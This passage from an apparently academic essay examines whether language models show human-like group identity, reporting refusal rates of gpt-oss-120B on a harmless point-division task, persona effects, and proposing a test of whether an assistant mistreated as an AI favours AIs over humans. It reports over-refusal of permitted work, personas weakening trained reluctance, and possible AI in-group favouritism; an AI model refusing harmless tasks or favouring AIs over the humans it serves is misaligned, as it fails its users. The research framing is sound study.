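Bose tested the effect of recognition directly in September 2026 by asking gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups. Some prompts named the minimal-group study, while others described a routine task. The groups were either admirers of Klee and Kandinsky, as in the original, or had nonsense names assigned by a coin toss. Some prompts also included a one-sentence persona, either warm and cooperative or sceptical and independent. The model refused to divide the points at very different rates:

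| Groups | Study named | No persona | Cooperative persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Nonsense names | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Nonsense names | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Without a persona, naming the study increased refusals by 9.4 percentage points for the realistic groups and reduced them by the same amount for the invented ones. Bose suggests the name may have made it clear that dividing points between fictional groups was a harmless exercise. If the 160 calls in each condition were independent, chance alone would produce a change this large about 2% to 3% of the time. But the calls reused a small set of items, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent.

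The personas had a much clearer effect. Each persona reduced refusals in every row, although neither told the model how to divide the points. The cooperative persona mentioned valuing group harmony, but the sceptical one did not mention groups. A role can therefore weaken a model's trained reluctance, so an experiment that gives its agents personalities may find group bias that the ordinary assistant would refuse to show. Bose ran this test on only one model and did not try a persona without personality traits, such as a bare name.

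Refusals also distort the measured bias because the averages leave them out. When the prompt named the study and the groups were realistic, the model gave its own group an advantage of about 0.22 to 0.25 of the total points, compared with about 0.35 in people. If 24% of responses were refusals, and the model would otherwise have split the points evenly in those cases, an advantage of 0.22 among the rest would fall to about 0.17 overall.

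Most of the label effects that Soffer and colleagues found became too small to distinguish from chance when models reasoned step by step. That fits a weak habit that training can override. But their questions had correct answers, so reasoning may have helped simply by making the answer clearer. A question about how close a model feels to other AIs has no correct answer, and reasoning could give the model more room to develop a story. Models' written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what influenced them, because it often omits the cues that changed their answers.

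In Chen's experiment, agents' identification with their group had not recovered fifteen rounds after members of that group attacked them. But the record of the attack was still in the prompt, so this is not evidence of lasting resentment. Researchers could delete the record. If the agents' answers then return to normal, the agents were responding to the text in the prompt.

If the answers do not return to normal, the model's own earlier replies may be keeping the resentful character going, so a further test should delete those too. All the explanations predict no effect in a new session without notes, because nothing remains of the mistreatment. In the overwork experiment, attitudes carried over because the notes put text about past treatment into the new session. A lasting change to the model itself would require further training, for example on records of hostile sessions.

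### What models lack, and why they may still act like people

The rejection-identification model assumes that people need to belong, so exclusion leads them to identify more strongly with their own group. No one has established that language models have this need. As Soffer and colleagues point out, they have no reputation to protect and face no penalty for standing alone.

Self-esteem has no established counterpart in language models either. The closest is the association Lehr and colleagues found between "me" and pleasant words. To work as self-esteem does, this association would have to weaken when people reject the model and recover when the model identifies with other AIs. No known experiment has tested this. Lehr and colleagues say their results do not show that the models have a human sense of self.

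People and language models also differ in memory. The Welsh-speaking student can connect a snub this week with one from last year, and repeated experiences may convince her that prejudice is pervasive. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats lasting internal memory as necessary for authentic social identities to form in simulations. Most agents have only the text of the current session and any saved notes, and a new instance may not treat those notes as its own past.

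A model could still behave as if it had these needs, because predicting what characters do requires some representation of what they want. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a base model continued a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. The model wrote this behaviour without having a career of its own, and it could similarly write an Assistant that seeks allies after rejection without needing allies itself.

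Language models would probably resemble people only in part. People often judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same, which psychologists call the black-sheep effect. Several of Chen's models instead treated a cheat from their own group more leniently than one from outside it. Researchers therefore need to test each part of the human pattern separately.

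### A proposal for a direct test

A direct test of the rejection-identification model could give an assistant ordinary office work under a simulated manager, with no mention of psychology and no assigned personality. The researchers would randomly choose one of four versions of each session:

- **AIs as a class:** The manager repeatedly rejects adequate work and says that AIs can't be trusted to do it properly.
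- **This instance only:** The manager rejects the work just as rudely but blames this assistant alone and praises other AIs.
- **An unrelated group:** The assistant's work is accepted, but it sees the manager treat human contractors this way because they are contractors.
- **Neutral control:** The manager accepts the work and mistreats nobody.

The sessions should match in length, and the three hostile versions should be equally rude. Otherwise, a difference could come from longer conversations or harsher language rather than from who the target was.

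Afterwards, the researchers would ask the assistant whether the manager had treated AIs unfairly, and how close it felt to AIs and to humans. They should report the two closeness ratings separately, so that readers don't mistake hostility to humans for attachment to AIs. They could ask these questions in a copy of the session, as Abdurahman and colleagues did.

A colleague would then ask the original assistant for help, and helping would use up steps that the assistant needs to finish its own task. The colleague would be an AI in half the sessions and a human with the same problem in the other half. Chen's results suggest that measures that require a sacrifice can detect change. When a member of their group succeeded, the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that gave up a point to display the group's badge rose from 0% to 79%.

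The rejection-identification model predicts that mistreatment of AIs as a class will increase closeness to AIs more than any other version. If the assistant acts on that closeness, the gap between its help for AIs and its help for humans should also grow most in that version. A similar rise in closeness after personal mistreatment would suggest that any grievance is enough to cause it. If seeing the contractors mistreated had the same effect, hostile text alone could explain the result.

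The assistant is a target in two of the versions but only a witness in the version with contractors. This matters because Chen's agents lost about half as much identification from watching a group member suffer as from being the victim. Another version, in which the assistant only sees the manager mistreat other AIs, would help separate the effect of being a target from that of witnessing mistreatment.

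The same design could help distinguish the explanations. Researchers could repeat it with a persona that suggests a downtrodden worker, with reasoning turned on and off, and with the hostile messages deleted before the final questions. They could also compare the assistant with its base model to see what later training changed, and ask fresh copies of the model to guess the study's purpose.

How many sessions would this need? Let *d* be the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number of independent units per condition is:

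*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

With *d* = 0.3, this gives:

2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09 = 174.2

The test therefore needs about 175 units per condition, or 700 in all, to detect an effect of *d* = 0.3. That is about the size of the average harm to mental health in the human experiments that Emmer and colleagues combined. The effect on identification may be smaller, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,570 units per condition. Comparing the class version with each of the other three also makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% threshold by three to correct for this raises the requirement for *d* = 0.3 from 175 to about 233 units per condition.

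These units must be independent, so 175 answers to one prompt would not be enough. Repeating a prompt shows how a model responds to that wording, including any quirk in how the manager speaks. If researchers remove the randomness from the model's answers, they may get almost the same answer 175 times. A better unit is a separately written scenario with its own job, manager and wording.

Suppose that researchers write *k* scenarios for a condition and collect *m* answers to each, and that answers to the same scenario have a correlation of ρ. The effective number of independent answers is:

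*k* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 10 scenarios, 100 answers to each and an invented correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same scenario, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 30.7, or about 33, independent ones. Collecting more answers to the same scenarios barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, which is also about 33. Writing 175 scenarios and using each once would be far more informative.

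Researchers could use fewer scenarios by writing all four versions of each one and comparing them directly, since much of the variation between scenarios would then cancel out. If scores on two versions of the same scenario correlated at 0.5, about 88 scenarios would be enough to detect an effect of *d* = 0.3.

When agents interact, they influence one another, so the independent unit is the whole simulated society. Chen therefore reduced each society to a single value for every comparison. With four to eight societies per condition, those experiments could reliably detect large effects but not an effect of 0.3. Even 175 independent scenarios would show only how one model responds, so a claim about language models in general would require repeating the test on models from several developers.
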